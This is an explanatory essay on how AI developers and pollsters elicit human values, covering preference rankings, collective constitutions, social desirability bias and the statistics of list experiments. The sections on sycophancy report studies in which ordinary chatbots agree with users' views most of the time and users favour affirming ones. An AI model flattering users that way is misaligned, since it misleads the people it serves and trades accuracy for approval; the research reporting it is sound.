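# What surveys and collective constitutions miss about human values

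## How values are elicited, and how a disposition can be missed

Value elicitation means asking or observing people to learn what they value. Pollsters have done this with national samples since the 1930s. AI companies started much more recently, because they need to know how people want their systems to behave. Their procedures differ, but all record what people say or choose in response to particular questions. These procedures can therefore miss tendencies that people deny, cannot report or are never asked about. Finding such a tendency does not settle whether an AI system should act on it.

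### Why developers ask, and what they collect

A language model first learns to predict how a text will continue. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) that doing this well does not make a model safe to use or good at any given task. A user who asks whether to quit his job could get a hundred fluent replies, and prediction alone does not pick out the good ones. A more intelligent model will not necessarily find them either. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not show which trade-offs between values to make.

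Developers collect judgements from people, most often by asking them to compare answers. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read up to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They also rated and wrote criteria, short statements of what a good answer should do or avoid, which OpenAI later released as a dataset called CoVal. Opinion surveys ask more general questions. For *AI Risk Prioritization*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public in June 2023. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, brief its members, have them discuss the issues in moderated groups and then survey them again. A constitution here is a written list of principles that developers use to train a model or judge its behaviour. The public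 can help write one, as about 1,000 Americans did in 2023 for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. An alignment dataset is a collection of human rankings, ratings, reasons or rules that developers use to train or test a model.

Developers use people's rankings of answers to fit a reward function, a formula that gives higher scores to the answers people ranked higher. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it produces answers that score well. Using a written principle adds a step, in which a person or another model compares answers against the principle, and developers use those judgements in place of the rankings. Either way, the model learns whatever the judgements rewarded, including things the judges would never have put into words.

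### Value, attitude, preference, disposition

Researchers seldom explain what they mean by a value. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 90% treated values as measurable. These figures need some discounting, partly because the sample came from papers that cite four founding works, all about training models on human preferences, which made some of the heavy reliance on preferences inevitable. The annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. But a separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found that definitions vary, are often shallow and are sometimes absent, so the general finding looks sound even if the 79% figure is imprecise.

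*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the dominant approach to alignment for substituting preferences for values, and lists this first among the approach's assumptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference ordering shows that A ranks above B, but not why. Someone may rank a flattering answer first because they think it is the most accurate, because they like its tone, or because they are tired and it is the shortest.

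Four words need separating here, and a novelist who shows drafts of his new book to other people can serve for all of them.

Suppose a writer believes that writers ought to hear the truth about their work, and would defend that belief in an argument. This is a value he endorses. He also dislikes his blunt editor, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one thing. He would still rather send a draft to the editor than to his sister, who likes everything, because the editor catches mistakes. This is a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference always compares one item with another. Praise also lifts the writer's mood for days, and he tends to send the next chapter to whoever praised the last one. This is a disposition, a lasting tendency to want, feel or choose in a certain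 way, whether or not the person approves of it or knows about it.

One man can have all four without contradiction. A survey that asks whether he wants honest feedback will detect the value, and a choice between editor and sister will reveal the preference. The disposition is harder to detect because it concerns what he would do under certain conditions, which may not arise while anyone is looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses the example of a glass in packing material. Many philosophers hold that the glass is still fragile, though it would not break if struck, because the packing masks the disposition. Some disagree and hold that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when unwrapped. An interview can mask the novelist's disposition in the same way, because it involves no draft or compliment and he is on his best behaviour.

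### Is the novelist unusual?

What people say they value in AI probably doesn't predict which AI they will like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, start from an international survey in which people describing their expectations of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version ended up right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. But participants rated it lower than the ordinary model for satisfaction (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41), respect and trust. The survey and the experiment involved different people, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, and Naveed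 and Fain could not tell whether the disagreement or the tone put people off.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer on the second point because they gave all their chatbots identical instructions on tone. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with a third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Yet in a separate group of 228 people, those asked about an AI system rated validation as much less important than did those asked about someone close to them.

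People seem to want only so much flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clear preference for unconditional validation, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no demand for more flattery than an ordinary model already provides. Both results can be right because ordinary models already flatter users. The one in Naveed and Fain's tests agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. Some of this preference also appears in alignment datasets. In the three collections of human rankings that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines, the preferred answers were on average somewhat more validating, though ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

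### Five ways to go missing

Suppose a researcher asks the novelist what he wants from an AI system that comments on his writing. He answers "frank criticism", and the finished dataset contains nothing about praise. Praise could be absent for at least five reasons, and they call for different remedies.

**He denies it to others.** The novelist knows that he lives for compliments but would be embarrassed to tell a stranger. This is the ordinary case of social desirability bias, the error that comes from wishing to look good. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) explains such errors in terms of a "social referent", the person or body whose reaction the respondent has in mind. We can therefore test for the bias by making it impossible for the referent to learn his answer. If he admits in secret what he denies face to face, he was hiding it from others.

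**He denies it to himself.** Here secrecy changes nothing, because the referent he wants to impress is himself, a possibility that Blair and colleagues expressly allow. The sign to look for is an answer that stays the same in complete privacy while his conduct steadily contradicts it. Give him three unlabelled readers, and he goes back to the flatterer week after week. There is a near neighbour to rule out, since he may simply never have noticed. One could show him the tally. A man who had not noticed will probably revise his answer, and a man in denial will explain that the flattering reader happened to be right. (Sometimes, of course, the flattering reader *was* right, so this is evidence and not proof.)

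**He has no settled attitude.** Perhaps he had never thought about the matter. He said "frank criticism" because the previous question was about honesty, and after a bad review he would have said "encouragement". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists think people construct many of their preferences when asked. A researcher can test for this by repeating the question on another day, with harmless changes of wording and order, and by observing his choices. If both his answers and his choices vary, he was concealing nothing stable, whereas in self-denial the choices stay consistent. The error here is the opposite of missing a disposition, because the record contains an attitude the man does not have.

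A survey can miss a disposition because nobody asked about it. Suppose a man loves praise and would cheerfully say so, but the questionnaire covers only accuracy, privacy and bias. Reading the questionnaire reveals the omission, and asking him the missing question confirms it, because he answers at once, in public, and gives the same answer a month later. The hard part is thinking of the question. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected in advance shaped the feedback it received.

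*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that report public surveys about AI. Of these, 38 don't mention testing their materials before collecting data, and 11 had no author from the country under study. While preparing their own pilot survey in six countries, Tahaei and colleagues learned from people who knew Japan that asking people there for a "story" about AI might elicit either facts or gossip. A team without such advisers would not have known to ask differently. The review covers only academic papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and some teams may have tested their questions without reporting it.

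**A disposition can be removed after a respondent states it.** The novelist wrote "Start with what is good, I need that" in the comment box, but a cleaning program deleted the remark as unclear, or an editor dropped it because it clashed with the more popular "be blunt". Only comparing the raw answers with the finished product will reveal this. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison partly possible by publishing a fuller set of criteria beside a version cut to about four compatible ones per prompt. Respondents can rarely check. Tahaei and colleagues observe that researchers may use, report or disregard parts of the results as they see fit, and that participants have no say in it.

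A survey can miss one disposition for several of these reasons at once. It makes sense to check the questionnaire and the raw answers first, since they are easy to inspect, before turning to secrecy, repetition and the observation of choices. Otherwise a researcher may conclude that someone is repressing a disposition when the survey never asked about it.

### Notation, and why more respondents do not help

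Blair and colleagues provide most of the notation. Let D* be 1 if a person has some trait and 0 if he does not, and let D be his answer to a direct question about it. The prevalence of the trait, π*, is the average of D* over the population. A direct question estimates π, the average of D among those who answer, and its bias is δ = π − π*. We can add Q, the set of questions that researchers actually asked. The notation assumes that each person has exactly one true D*, which is false for people with no settled attitude.

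| What happened | In the notation | What ten times as many respondents would add |
|---|---|---|
| He denies it to others | D differs from D*, but matches it in secret | More denials, at the same rate |
| He denies it to himself | D differs from D* even in secret | More denials, at the same rate |
| He has no settled attitude | No single D* exists | A precise average of improvised answers |
| Nobody asked | The question is not in Q, so there is no D | More answers to other questions |
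| He said it, and someone removed it | D matches D*, but the final dataset omits it | More raw answers for the same cut |

Sample size affects a different kind of error, which comes from chance in who is sampled. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(π(1 − π)/n). When π is one half, a sample of 385 gives a margin of five percentage points, the benchmark Tahaei and colleagues cite. This margin does not include δ. The expected squared error of a direct question is δ² + π(1 − π)/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

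Suppose that 60% of people have the novelist's taste for praise, that a third of those people deny it, and that nobody claims it falsely. A direct question will then find about 40%, so δ is minus 20 points. With 385 respondents, the margin of error is about five points. With 38,500 it falls to half a point, and the researchers will feel much surer of a figure that is still 20 points too low. The surveys that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed already had a median sample of 607. Fourteen of the 44 papers also described their samples as representative, and the reviewers warn of an "illusion of representation", but even a perfectly representative sample would not change δ.

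Adding respondents can make it harder to identify values that people imply but don't state. In its 2025 project, OpenAI tried two ways of turning responses into proposed rules: a researcher-led method, in which the researcher read the responses as a whole, and a fully automated one. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to work less well as the number of participants grows.

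## Social desirability bias: what people deny, and to whom

Two kinds of false answer contribute to the bias of a direct question, δ = π − π*, because some people deny a trait they have and others claim one they lack. Let d be the fraction of people with the trait who deny it, and c the fraction of people without it who claim it. Then

δ = (1 − π*) × c − π* × d

Blair and colleagues give the two halves of this formula separately, one for traits that people overreport and one for traits that they underreport.

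The bias depends on both how common the trait is and how readily people lie about it. When 60% of people shared the novelist's taste for praise and a third of them denied it, the bias was minus 20 points. If only 6% shared it, the same rate of denial would give a bias of minus 2 points, which most pollsters would ignore. A small bias is therefore poor evidence that people who have the trait admitted it.

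False answers can also cancel out. Suppose 40% of people have a trait, 30% of those who have it deny it, and 20% of everyone else claims it. The survey will report the correct 40%, although 24% of respondents gave a false answer. These errors don't affect a pollster who needs only the total, but a developer who trains a model on each person's answers will be training it on the false ones too.

### Who is listening?

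Blair and colleagues find the term "social desirability" imprecise, partly because it leaves open who desires the answer and why the respondent should care. Their social reference theory holds that a question's sensitivity distorts someone's answer if, and only if, all of these are true:

- He has a social referent in mind, who may be himself.
- He thinks the referent could learn his answer, at least approximately.
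- He thinks he knows which answer the referent prefers (it may be no answer at all).
- He thinks that answering otherwise would cost him or someone else something, such as embarrassment, a fine or a beating.

These beliefs can be mistaken. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a survey project in Africa, differ widely on who they think sponsors it. A promise of anonymity works only on people who trust it, and distrust can be reasonable. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

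Racism shows why the referent matters. Blair and colleagues remark that people may want to hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Imagine two circles of friends, in each of which 30% would be upset if a black family moved in next door. In the first, saying so would end friendships, and half of those who would be upset deny it, so the bias is minus 15 points. In the second, people admire such talk, a few friends sit in on the interview, and a fifth of those who would not be upset say they would be, so the bias is plus 14 points. An analyst who pools equal numbers from both circles will get 29.5% and may well conclude that nobody misreported their views.

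Under a dictatorship, people may hide their views out of fear of punishment as well as a wish to look good. Blair and colleagues quote polls in which 89% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin and 93% of Chinese respondents supported the central government. Citizens there have the regime in mind when they answer, know from propaganda which answers it wants, may suspect that informers can see their responses, and risk harassment or prison. These are the conditions for bias, but they don't show how large it is. If half of Putin's opponents pretended to support him and no supporters hid their support, true support would be 78%. If four-fifths pretended, it would be 45%.

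Enjoyment of flattery is a much milder case. Face to face, the novelist probably assumes that the interviewer respects people who can take criticism and thinks less of vain ones. All the conditions hold, but he risks only a moment's embarrassment, so we would expect some denial, but much less than for a crime. Backstage, among actors who joke about needing applause, even that embarrassment disappears. On a web form that he believes is anonymous, the only referent left may be himself. These guesses follow from the theory and could be wrong. Blair and colleagues suggest testing such guesses by asking respondents what they think the relevant people want to hear.

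### Fooling others, fooling oneself and forgetting

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable answers according to whom they deceive. Impression management means deliberately shaping one's answers to look good to others. Self-deceptive enhancement means giving overly favourable answers that one sincerely believes. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, measures the two separately. One impression management item is "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught", and one self-deception item is "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right". *Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026) describes later work that distinguished people who see themselves as superheroes, exceptionally brave or able, from those who see themselves as saints.

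Privacy helps only with impression management, so answers that protect the respondent's self-image need a different remedy. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking about other people instead, or opening with a sentence that makes the embarrassing answer seem normal. Neither method is dependable. Asking about friends relies on respondents projecting their own tastes onto them, and people often misjudge their friends. Forgiving introductions made no consistent difference in an online survey on four sensitive topics. In a survey about sexual media, one such introduction raised admissions only among people who scored high on a social desirability scale.

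Counting the self as a referent also makes social reference theory harder to refute. If someone answers falsely in complete privacy, we can always say he was hiding the truth from himself. That explanation needs separate support, because he may have forgotten. A person who votes in most elections may honestly believe he voted in one he missed. Blair and colleagues count self-deception as sensitivity bias and forgetting as ordinary error, even though both produce the same wrong answer.

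### Checking answers against records

Voting is useful for separating these explanations because many countries record who voted. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. If false claims explained the whole gap, about 30% of non-voters must have made them. But non-voters may also have been less willing to take the survey. Studies can separate these causes by matching respondents to their own voting records rather than comparing totals, and Blair and colleagues report that the most recent of these found false reports to be a major part of the gap.

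The Norwegian election surveys have matched such records from 1969 to 2021. According to figures Bursztyn and colleagues compiled, about 26% of non-voters claimed to have voted, while only 1% of voters said they had not. Studies of the 2017 elections in Britain and New Zealand found that 27% and 29% of non-voters, respectively, falsely claimed to have voted. These rates are close to the 30% from 1952. The bias in reported turnout was much smaller, about two or three points in each case, because these samples had far fewer non-voters.

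Vanity could explain why people overreport voting more often than they underreport it, but so could forgetfulness among regular voters. In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form. Overreporting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web, and underreporting was 0.3% in both. Memory should have been equally good in the two groups, so the interviewer probably accounts for the extra 1.4 points, or about a third of the overreporting by telephone. The rest could be forgetting, self-deception or concern about whoever reads the form.

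People have stronger reasons to lie about drug use. Blair and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, in which 30–70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. At those rates, if 10% of a population uses drugs and nobody else claims to, 3–7% of the population would report using them when asked directly.

Removing the interviewer does not always make people more candid. In a study of people known to have committed social security fraud, 25% of the 99 people interviewed face to face admitted it, compared with 19% of the 47 who answered on a computer. Chance could explain the difference, but the result gives no sign that using a computer made people more candid. They may have feared the benefits office more than the interviewer, and answering on a computer would not ease that fear.

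### What the Atlas found

*The Social Desirability Atlas* collects 19 studies of this kind, covering crime, economic circumstances, education, health, moral conduct and voting. Bursztyn and colleagues included only studies that could check each person's answers, for example against official registers, blood tests or behaviour in an experiment. Totals alone can mislead when a sample differs from the population, and they do not show how many people lied in each direction. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three reasons for misreporting: material costs, concern about what others think, and concern about one's own self-image.

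They could calculate both error rates for some of the studies. The published figures are rounded, so the rates don't always reproduce the reported share exactly.

| Behaviour | True share | Of those who did it, share who denied it | Of those who didn't, share who claimed it | Share reporting it | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 43% | 85% | 5% | 9% | −34 |
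| Smoking, female soldiers | 26% | 33% | 2% | 19% | −7 |
| Smoking during pregnancy, Norway | 15% | 18% | 1% | 13% | −2 |
| Cheating in a dice game | 4% | 29% | 1% | 4% | 0 |
| COVID vaccination, Québec | 67% | 2% | 8% | 69% | +2 |
| Completing tertiary education, Norway | 37% | 4% | 12% | 43% | +6 |

For the undesirable behaviours, denials are far more common than false confessions, and for the desirable ones the pattern reverses. Random mistakes would not normally produce this pattern. In the table, the ratio for undesirable behaviours is mostly between 15 and 30 to one, so the paper's description of the difference as several orders of magnitude is too strong.

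The largest gaps concern business tax evasion, social security fraud and some forms of cheating, where self-reports were less than half the true figure. Self-reports about education were the most accurate. In one small study, 30% of students had failed a class and 29% said so. Self-reports of vaccination and of applying for unemployment insurance were also close to the records. But the topic alone doesn't reliably predict accuracy. In the dice game, the share of players who said they had cheated matched the true share, while in another game run by the same researchers, about 24% cheated and 2% admitted it. The dice game total was correct only because a few players from the much larger honest majority falsely confessed, which offset the 29% of cheats who denied it.

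The Atlas is less informative about values, because no register records them. It mentions racial attitudes as an area without individual benchmarks. The study closest to a values survey asked people whether they would return money sent to them by mistake. About 65% said they would, and 32% returned it. Some of this gap must come from a wish to look good, since 63% of those who kept the money had said they would return it. But people also seem to have been bad at predicting their own conduct, since 30% of those who returned the money had said they would not, and people rarely lie to look worse than they are.

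### Do desirability scales detect liars?

If some people habitually make themselves look good, a researcher might identify them and correct their answers. Allen Edwards published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1957, and Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published another in 1960. The items usually describe admirable but rare conduct, such as never gossiping. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) explains the assumption that anyone who claims many such virtues must be lying. Researchers have used high scores to discard respondents or adjust their other answers.

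Some people really don't gossip, but they get the same score as people who lie about it, so correcting their answers makes the data worse. Psychologists call this the dispute over style (a habit of describing oneself favourably) and substance (having the virtues one claims).

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. People who scored high on these scales tended to be less neurotic, and the spouses' ratings supported the view that the scales were measuring real differences in personality. Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability Scales*, combined many studies that had ratings from several people. They found that scores partly reflect inflated self-description, but reflect conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness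 more. Lanz and colleagues object that friends and spouses flatter too, which could make an inflated self-description look accurate.

Lanz and colleagues therefore looked at behaviour in the dictator game, in which one player receives money and alone decides how much to give another, and in similar games. They gathered 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had played one of these games and taken a desirability scale. They argued that high scorers should be less generous if the scales detect lying and more generous if the scales detect virtue. The correlation between scores and generosity was 0.04, which is practically zero. It was 0.07 in games with imaginary money and 0.02 in games with real money, which fits the idea that some high scorers are generous only when it costs them nothing.

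Lanz and colleagues think social desirability scales probably measure a mixture of embellishment and real traits, and advise against using them. The advice seems right, but the scales' lack of correlation with generosity doesn't settle what they measure. If generous and selfish people embellished equally, even a perfect measure of embellishment wouldn't correlate with generosity. One experiment in their collection gives better evidence for a mixture. High scorers gave more with imaginary money than with real money, as people who embellish would, but they also cheated less in a separate task.

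Following the same people from one situation to another is more revealing. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* tested two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, when they were applying for their programme and again three years later. They scored higher on socially desirable responding as applicants, when they had an obvious reason to impress. But the people who scored highest as applicants still tended to score highest later, so the scores also reflected lasting differences between people.

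Researchers still disagree about what that lasting thing is. Uziel (2010), in *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, reviewed the evidence on impression management scales and concluded that they measure response style poorly. He proposed that they instead measure self-control around other people. Perinelli followed 2,648 Dutch people over six yearly surveys. Their scores rose on average but stayed in much the same rank order, and were related to personality and job satisfaction. He takes this as support for a real trait. But a lifelong habit of exaggerating one's virtues would also be stable, and people with that habit may also exaggerate how satisfied they are with their jobs. The study can't rule this out because every measure was a self-report.

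Another approach, which Perinelli credits to Alexander and colleagues (2025), is to ask people directly whether they adjusted their answers to meet others' expectations. This separates behaviour in one survey from a general concern about other people's opinions. But it relies on people who have just lied to admit it, and it misses those who have deceived themselves.

### Values that look good

The dispute matters especially for values, because people consider them desirable by definition. Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, gave the Crowne–Marlowe scale and a values survey to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. If people who scored high on the Crowne–Marlowe scale were only trying to look good, they would rate all values as more important and copy the priorities of people around them. If they really cared more about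 getting along with others, they would favour conformity, security, benevolence and tradition, and care less for pleasure, excitement, independence, achievement and power.

Both samples showed the second pattern. There was weak evidence that high scorers rated everything higher, and no evidence that they copied the people around them. Independence and tradition are better tests than benevolence and power, because someone pretending would rate benevolence high and power low anyway. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* describes an earlier study in which people rated independence above tradition. Where that is the prevailing view, someone who only wanted to fit in would rate independence higher, whereas someone who really cared about harmony would rate it lower.

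Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, repeated the exercise with 224 mostly young Italians and measured Paulhus's two components separately. Impression management was again associated with values that favour social harmony, but self-deceptive enhancement showed a different pattern. Combining the two in a single desirability score can therefore obscure how each relates to values.

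The study of self-reported and indirect measures offers some support for the other side. Its 73 participants completed a values questionnaire and a timed sorting task meant to reveal the same values without asking about them. People high in impression management claimed more benevolence and less interest in power on the questionnaire, but impression management had no significant relationship with results on the sorting task. We would expect this pattern if they were polishing their answers. But with so few people, only correlations above about 0.23 would be significant, so the study could have missed a modest real relationship.

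Statistical correction is risky while this remains unsettled. Suppose a researcher lowers each person's benevolence rating by the amount that their social desirability score predicts. If Schwartz and colleagues are right, the people whose ratings fall most will include many who care about others and said so truthfully.

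## How a list experiment works and what it costs

A list experiment, also called the item count technique, is a survey design in which people report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. This lets people tell the truth about an embarrassing trait without the interviewer learning who has it. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the technique in her 1984 dissertation, where she used it to study drug use.

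A researcher first writes a few harmless statements, the control items, each true of some people and false of others. The researcher then randomly splits respondents into two groups. The control group sees only the control items, while the treatment group also sees a sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, so an answer such as "three" reveals very little about the person who gave it. The researcher then subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Suppose we tried this on writers, with "I favour readers who praise me" as the sensitive statement. If the control group averaged 1.9 and the treatment group 2.5, the difference would be 0.6, and we would estimate that the statement is true of 60% of the writers.

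### Vote buying in Kenya

After Kenya's 2007 elections, the political scientist Eric Kramon surveyed 1,927 people about politicians who pay for votes. The handouts ranged from 1 to 20 dollars, according to *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya* (2017). Blair and colleagues use the survey to illustrate the method. Interviewers read out a list of things that might have happened to people during the campaign and asked how many had happened to them. There were four control items:

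- Politicians put up posters or signs in their area.
- They read a newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign.
- They met a politician to discuss his or her candidacy.
- They discussed the campaign with a chief or another traditional leader.

One treatment group heard a fifth item about having received money from a party or politician, and a second heard one about having voted for a party or politician because of such money.

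| Group | One item | Two items | Three items | Four items | Five items | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 622 | 1.730 |
| "Received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1.934 |
| "Influenced by money" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1.965 |

Subtracting the control average gives 0.204 for receiving money and 0.235 for being influenced by it. The table has no column for people who answered zero, but its counts match the estimates and sample sizes in the article's supplementary materials, so the published calculation includes nobody who gave that answer.

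Kramon's survey also asked people directly, and 23.0% said they had received money, close to the list estimate of 20.4%. But only 7.6% said it had influenced their vote, compared with a list estimate of 23.5%. That gap of 16 points has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Kenyans were apparently much more willing to say that they took the money than that it influenced their vote.

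The 23.5% figure is probably too high, though. Only people who received a handout could have sold their votes for one, so the figure implies that practically all of them voted as they were paid to. The estimate's interval runs from about 13% to 34%, and the true share may well be near the low end. Even 13% would be well above the share who admitted to selling their votes.

### Why the subtraction works

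Let Y(0) be the number of control items that apply to someone, and let D* be 1 if he has the sensitive trait and 0 if he does not, as before. In the control group he reports Y(0). In the treatment group, if he is honest, he reports Y(0) + D*. The average of D* is the prevalence π*, so

treatment average − control average = (average of Y(0) + π*) − average of Y(0) = π*

Random assignment makes the average of Y(0) the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The researcher never has to know which items applied to which person.

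A list experiment requires two assumptions besides random assignment. "No design effects" means that adding the sensitive item does not change people's answers about the control items. This would fail if someone lowered his whole count to distance himself from the item about bribes. It could also fail when people aren't trying to hide anything, because they may judge items by comparison with the others on the list. "No liars" means that everyone in the treatment group counts the sensitive item truthfully.

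People at either end of the scale have the most reason to lie. If a Kenyan took money and all four control items also apply to him, his truthful answer is "five", which reveals that he took the money just as answering a direct question would. He may therefore say "four", which survey researchers call a ceiling effect. An answer of "none" is just as revealing, since it shows that the respondent lacks the trait. That is harmless if the trait is taking bribes, but not if it is supporting Vladimir Putin. A Russian who opposes Putin and to whom none of the control items apply might therefore say "one", which is called a floor effect.

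Good control items keep most people from counting either none or all of them. Campaign posters were presumably familiar to nearly everyone in Kenya, while few people had met a politician. Only 4% of the control group counted all four items, so ceiling effects could have lowered the estimates by at most about four points.

Choosing control items is harder for some subjects. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* used having to leave home, being part of a prisoner exchange and witnessing a killing. These experiences probably often happened to the same people. Someone who had suffered all three as well as sexual violence would have to answer "four", which would reveal the sexual violence.

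People may also lie in different directions. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) warns that researchers usually assume the sensitive answer is the same for everyone, either having a trait or lacking it, and that tests for lying can mislead if it differs across subgroups. In the two circles of friends described earlier, one ashamed of racism and the other proud of it, people would misreport their counts in opposite directions. Pooling the two groups could hide both distortions, as it did with direct questions.

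### Checking the assumptions

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, proposed a test for design effects that estimates the share of each type of respondent. In the Kenyan control group, 46.6% of people counted at most one item, compared with 36.0% in the group whose list included receiving money. If the assumptions hold, the difference consists of people with exactly one control item who had also received money, so they make up about 10.6% of the population. Repeating this at each count gives the share of every type, and none is negative for either Kenyan item. In another survey, which Blair and Imai (2022) analysed, one type had an estimated share of −1.7%. A true share cannot be negative, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.022), so this points to a design effect.

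Passing this test is only weak evidence of honesty. If a tenth of the people who took bribes left the bribes out of their counts, all the shares could still be positive. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) argues that no statistical test can check the "no liars" assumption, because the truthful answers are unknown.

Asking about the trait directly as well allows a partial check. Among people who openly say they have the trait, the treatment average should exceed the control average by exactly one. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2015) ran this check in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*. In six of 20 tests, the difference between the averages was significantly different from one. In one test, the difference for watching the news channel CNN was 0.70, and Aronow and colleagues suspect that some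 people had claimed to watch it because it sounded good. The check can't detect people who falsely deny a trait, because it covers only those who say they have it.

Carelessness can do as much damage as lying. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, work out what happens if a fraction p of people in both groups pick a number at random. With four control items, they average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so the method treats them as if half of them had the trait. The expected estimate becomes

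(1 − p) × π* + p × ½

If 5% of people have a trait and 10% answer at random, a list experiment will estimate the trait at about 9.5%, nearly twice the true figure. An and Liu also tested list experiments from five published articles and found that the assumptions failed in most of them.

Random answers can push a list estimate above the direct one, and that gap looks like proof that people were hiding something. In Kenya, random answers alone could not easily have produced the gap for influenced votes. If the direct figure of 7.6% were correct, about 37% of respondents would have had to answer at random to produce it. Around 6% of the treatment group would then have said "five", but only 1.4% did. Other kinds of carelessness, such as forgetting the start of a long list, would produce different patterns of answers.

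Some respondents also answer each item aloud, so the interviewer learns what the design was meant to conceal. Kao and Lust, in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, found that people in three countries revealed their answers to individual items more than half of the time. Older and less educated respondents did so most often.

### The price in precision

Even when the assumptions hold, secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. For a direct question put to N people, the variance of the estimate is

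π(1 − π) / (N − 1)

where π is the share who say yes. (Blair and colleagues write this out in terms of the true prevalence and the bias, but it comes to the same thing.) For a list experiment with two equal groups, they give

[π*(1 − π*) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

V is the variance of the control count, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive trait. C is positive if people with the trait tend to have more control items. The 4 appears because each average comes from only half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one average from the other adds their variances.

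Blair and colleagues work through an example survey of 2,000 people in which half have the trait and the direct question is off by 10 points. The numerator for the direct question is 0.24, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 1.10 percentage points. For the list, they use averages from past studies, 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. The numerator is then 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, and the standard error is 4.09 points. The variance is about 14 times as large, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Almost all of the extra variance comes from the control items, which also protect the respondent.

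It makes sense to compare the two methods by total error, which is the squared bias, δ², plus the variance for a direct question, and only the variance for a list if the assumptions hold. With the same values as before, the list has the lower total error once δ² exceeds roughly 3.1/N, which means a bias above 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents or above 3.9 points with 2,000. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives these corrected thresholds.

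With 385 writers, the threshold would be about nine points. A list would therefore be better in the earlier example where people denied liking praise, which produced a bias of 20 points, and the direct question would be far better in the example where the bias was two points.

*Nothing but the truth* applies this reasoning to a survey of sex workers in Senegal. When asked directly, 97% reported using condoms, but the list experiment put the figure at 80%. With a gap that large, a sample of 94 would have been enough to justify using a list, and the survey had a sample of 495. But this calculation assumes that the observed gap is the true bias, which is uncertain because the list estimate had a standard error of about six percentage points.

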